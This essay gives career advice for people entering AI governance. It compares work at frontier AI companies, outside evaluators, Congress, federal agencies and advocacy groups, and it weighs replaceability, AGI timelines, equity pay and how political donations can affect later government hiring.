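Taking a job also changes what other applicants do. Suppose an engineer would produce 10 units of value at an AI developer, while the next-best candidate would produce 7 there or 4 somewhere else. By accepting, the engineer adds 10 − 7 + 4 = 7 units. If the engineer could instead produce 8 units in a job at an outside evaluator that would otherwise stay empty, that job is the better choice. 80,000 Hours suggests asking hiring managers how the next-best candidate compares and what that person would do instead. An applicant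 can also ask how large a yearly donation the organisation would accept in place of their work.

Some people use this reasoning to excuse taking harmful jobs, arguing that somebody else would do them anyway. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that this excuse is weak. A company usually offers a job to the applicant it expects to do it best, so that person would probably do more harm than the runner-up. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that developers are short of skilled people, in which case an extra recruit increases the amount of work done.

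The example also counts only one year. Early in a career, a job may matter mostly for the skills, contacts and credentials it provides, which 80,000 Hours calls "career capital". These are worth less if little time remains to use them. Suppose a company job produces 10 units a year from the start, while a government career produces 2 a year for four years and 20 a year after that. The company job is ahead after five years, by 50 units to 28, but the government career is ahead after eight, by 88 to 80. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within five years should take the company job, unless they can enter government at a level that gives them influence immediately.

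Few people can do that. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior one usually takes so long. It is more positive about joining for people who are already senior or have built up a strong record elsewhere. Outsiders can prepare without joining the civil service. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a post by a technical worker who consulted about seven policy specialists, estimates that it takes 6 to 12 months to become established in policy circles. Nearly all the people its author knew in good government posts had become established in this way first.

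Nationality can decide the question regardless of the other considerations. Most US federal jobs require citizenship, although permanent residents can get some jobs in Congress. Intelligence and defence posts often require a security clearance, which can take many months. Current use of illegal drugs, including marijuana, which is still illegal under federal law, generally rules an applicant out. For an engineer from abroad, the 8 in the table might be close to 0 in Washington. But many think tanks hire non-citizens, and the engineer's own government may need the same skills.

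### Five jobs compared

80,000 Hours recommends US government work to people who are well suited to it, and its *Technical governance* gives the same rating to jobs that apply technical knowledge to policy. Its *AI safety advocacy* recommends advocacy only to people with an especially good fit. 80,000 Hours' verdict on jobs at frontier developers, which it last revised substantially in August 2024, is "it's complicated".

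| Job | What the person can change | What they may not say | Moving to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company policy or governance staff** | The safety framework, release procedures, the company's position on bills | Confidential plans and test results | Fairly easy, though governments and evaluators may worry about shares in the company |
| **Outside evaluator** | What a developer, and sometimes the public, knows about a model's dangers | Anything the access agreement keeps secret | Easy, since companies and governments need the same skills |
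| **Legislative aide** | The text of bills and the questions at hearings | Public opinions that embarrass the legislator | Easy into advocacy or corporate lobbying, hard into a job with the other party |
| **Agency official** | How a law works in practice, including technical standards and export rules | Classified information and companies' secrets | Fairly easy, though ethics rules limit some contact with former colleagues |
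| **Advocate** | Which proposals legislators hear about and how much pressure companies feel | Little by law, but careless criticism can cost access | Harder, especially for someone known for attacking companies |

Company staff can get results soonest, because the people who must agree work in the same building. 80,000 Hours thinks the framework Anthropic published in 2023 influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. But it thinks most jobs at a frontier developer, including those in sales, marketing and research on more capable models, mainly speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. It advises against taking these jobs unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. Applicants for safety roles also have reason to check what work they are being hired to do, since some companies have encouraged such applicants to try for other roles.

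Evaluators need many of the same technical skills as staff at AI companies but don't have to help sell the model. Technical governance jobs usually pay less than similar work in industry, although METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Technical skills are so scarce in Washington that even a bachelor's degree in computer science can be valuable. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the first US controls on advanced chips, in October 2022. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the limit. An official who understood chips might have drafted a limit that was harder to evade.

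Aides in Congress work either for one legislator or for a committee. Committee staff do more of the drafting, so their jobs are more influential and harder to get. People often start with a legislator who is active on AI before moving to a committee. The majority party's staff usually have more influence, and from January that will be the Democrats' staff in both chambers. State governments act faster than Congress, and fewer people compete for their jobs, but a federal law could override what they do.

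Agency officials are either political appointees, who set direction and usually leave with the president, or career civil servants, who carry out policy under both parties. The Commerce Department is a good place for either, since it contains the bodies that write technical standards and administer the chip controls. An official there may get more done in a year than a congressional aide whose bill never reaches a vote. But government mistakes are harder to reverse than a company's, and 80,000 Hours warns that an official's work could give the false impression that the risks are under control.

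Advocates need people skills more than deep technical knowledge. An expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours would rather newcomers "meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages". In a survey of AI safety leaders, advocacy ranked as the subfield with the fewest resources for its importance, but it still has few jobs. Since moving from government into advocacy is easier than the reverse, a person who likes both should usually try government first.

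People move into and out of AI companies. Leung, who argued in 2018 that companies should lead, later led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

### Should safety-minded people leave AI companies?

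After several safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, the AI policy writer Akash urged everyone on an AI developer's governance team, and many technical researchers, to spend at least two hours considering other jobs. Akash did not want them all to leave, but argued that one more person adds little inside a company, where colleagues have already thought hard about advanced AI and competitive pressure determines most of the important decisions. Akash thought governments were still unsure what to do, so someone who could explain a specific danger to national security officials might change a great deal.

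One objection was that if the most worried employees leave first, the average level of concern falls, and the next most worried have less reason to stay. Eventually a developer might have almost nobody left who would object to a reckless decision. Akash agreed this could happen if very many people left, but thought high pay, quick decisions and well-informed colleagues would still keep too many people at companies. Another commenter pointed out that government hiring is slow and saw nothing wrong with staying in a moderately useful company job until a government offer came with a start date.

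Akash also thought companies received too little criticism, because many people in AI safety hope to work for one and expect that criticising them would end their chances of being hired. On this view, a person can help by giving up that hope and speaking freely about the companies. Zach Stein-Perlman, whose website AI Lab Watch scored companies on safety, agreed that people hold back but preferred the word "evaluation" to "criticism", since criticism helps only if it is accurate.

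Some people go further and think nobody should work for a frontier developer. They argue that no company has a workable plan for controlling AI more capable than people, that one more researcher will not change this, and that a researcher who finds something important may have to keep it secret. 80,000 Hours accepts a rule of thumb against work that mainly speeds up AI, but allows exceptions because employees can study the most capable models, using more computing power than outsiders have. It also thinks that protecting a model from theft is probably useful even at an irresponsible company.

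Events since 2024 support each side, but for different kinds of work. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause fits Akash's view that competition limits what governance staff can achieve, and the dismissals at OpenAI show that staff who deal with outsiders can lose their jobs for it. But OpenAI's employees also persuaded Brockman to withdraw a $25 million political gift, which no outsider had managed. The case for leaving is therefore strongest for policy staff whose proposals managers keep rejecting, and much weaker for people who test models or guard their weights, because that work is useful even if they never persuade management.

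The effect of leaving also depends on how many like-minded colleagues have already left. If ten people on a team share Akash's concerns, the group probably loses little influence when the first two leave, but it may lose all it has left when the last two go. An employee should therefore consider who would stay behind as well as what the new job offers.

### Pay, shares and loyalty

All these judgements are harder for someone with a large salary and shares they will receive only if they stay. 80,000 Hours reports that this leads some people to stay at AI companies longer than they think they should. Suppose an employee will receive another $2 million in shares over the next two years. Leaving for a government agency costs them that $2 million on top of the lower salary, and any argument for staying will seem more persuasive than it is.

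The money can also be a good reason to stay. Neyman, who estimated the value of donations to Bores, guessed that creating one extra career in AI governance might cost $500,000 to $1 million in training. At that price, the $2 million could pay for two to four careers, although Neyman called the cost estimate a wild guess and did not know of a good way to fund such training. An employee who plans to give the money away should set the amount and date in advance, because otherwise they could use the plan to justify staying indefinitely.

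An employee could also refuse shares. In the comments on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, one reader thought minimising conflicts of interest was especially important for Carlsmith, whose judgement people might one day need to trust. Another replied that a warning may be more credible from an employee who would lose money if people acted on it. The second argument is strongest inside the company, because outsiders can't easily tell whether an employee who reassures them is being honest or protecting an investment.

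Colleagues can change a person's views even when no money is involved. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company, talking regularly to people who worry about the same risks, and staying ready to quit. It also suggests judging a company by actions that require it to give something up, since most of its staff already believe in it. That loyalty helped Altman return to OpenAI in 2023.

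Other employers create their own pressures. A political aide's career depends on a party, an evaluator needs companies to grant access, and an advocate needs donors. Career advisers have ties as well. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. A person can guard against these influences by writing down, before taking a job, what would make them leave, and giving the list to a friend who works elsewhere.

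### What a political donation can cost

Donating to a political candidate can keep the donor out of some government jobs. Campaigns have to name only their larger donors, but the platforms that process most online donations report even very small ones, and anyone can search the records. *Consider not donating under USD100 to political candidates* reports that people have accidentally ruled themselves out of AI policy jobs by donating less than $10.

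The risk that a political donation will cost someone a government job varies greatly between jobs. The White House closely checks the loyalty of its roughly 4,000 political appointees. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* describes someone who lost a fairly important appointment because of a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier. Such checks are illegal for the roughly 2.4 million civil servants, but there are signs that the Trump administration makes some anyway. The post estimates that donating more than $10,000 to Democrats currently makes it about 20% harder to join the civil service, though the effect is probably small for engineers. Donating to both parties does not make someone count as neutral.

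We can use Neyman's figures to compare this cost with the benefit of a gift. A $7,000 gift to Bores on the first day would have raised his chance of victory by about 0.08 percentage points. Neyman thought that ten ordinary careers in AI governance would do less good than Bores in Congress, but perhaps not ten times less. One career would then be worth between 1% and 10% of a victory. Suppose a donor has a 10% chance of going into government, and the gift cuts that chance by a fifth. The expected loss is 2% of a career, or between 0.02% and 0.2% of a victory, while the gift is worth 0.08% of a victory. The decision is close for this donor, but the gift would be clearly better for someone with a 1% chance of a government career and clearly worse for someone with a 50% chance.

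Small political donations are the worst choice, because they achieve little and still go on the record. Stein-Perlman, introducing a copy of *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, thinks the direct effects of large donations outweigh the personal downsides for almost everyone. He suggests that people thinking of giving less than $1,000 to Democrats give either nothing or a larger amount. The post itself advises people who are seriously considering policy work, and would serve in a Republican administration, mostly not to donate. People who could only imagine working with one party can give to that party's candidates.

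### Specialising while others cover the rest

Campos's advice that one worker should plan for a particular date is compatible with a community that prepares for several. Suppose AI may arrive early or late, and the first person to prepare for the actual date does 10 units of good, while a second adds 6. Two people who both prepare for the early date do 16 units of good if AI arrives then and none otherwise. If they prepare for different dates, they do 10 either way. Splitting up does more good on average unless the early date is more than 62.5% likely, so two people who both think AI will probably arrive soon may still do best to plan for different dates.

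Which AGI date each person should plan for also depends on comparative advantage. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, describes three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, in an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*. He argues that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because a new graduate has such different influence today from a senior official. The official can act immediately to prepare for early AGI, while the graduate would have little effect by then in most jobs and gives up less by spending two years on a master's degree in policy or in a junior post in Congress.

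The same division of labour works for political parties, with different people working with each. An aide or appointee can rarely serve both, and someone who tries to stay acceptable to both may end up trusted by neither. People who fit in with Republicans are especially valuable while Trump is president, because many of the experts who could fill his administration's AI posts have donated to Democrats.
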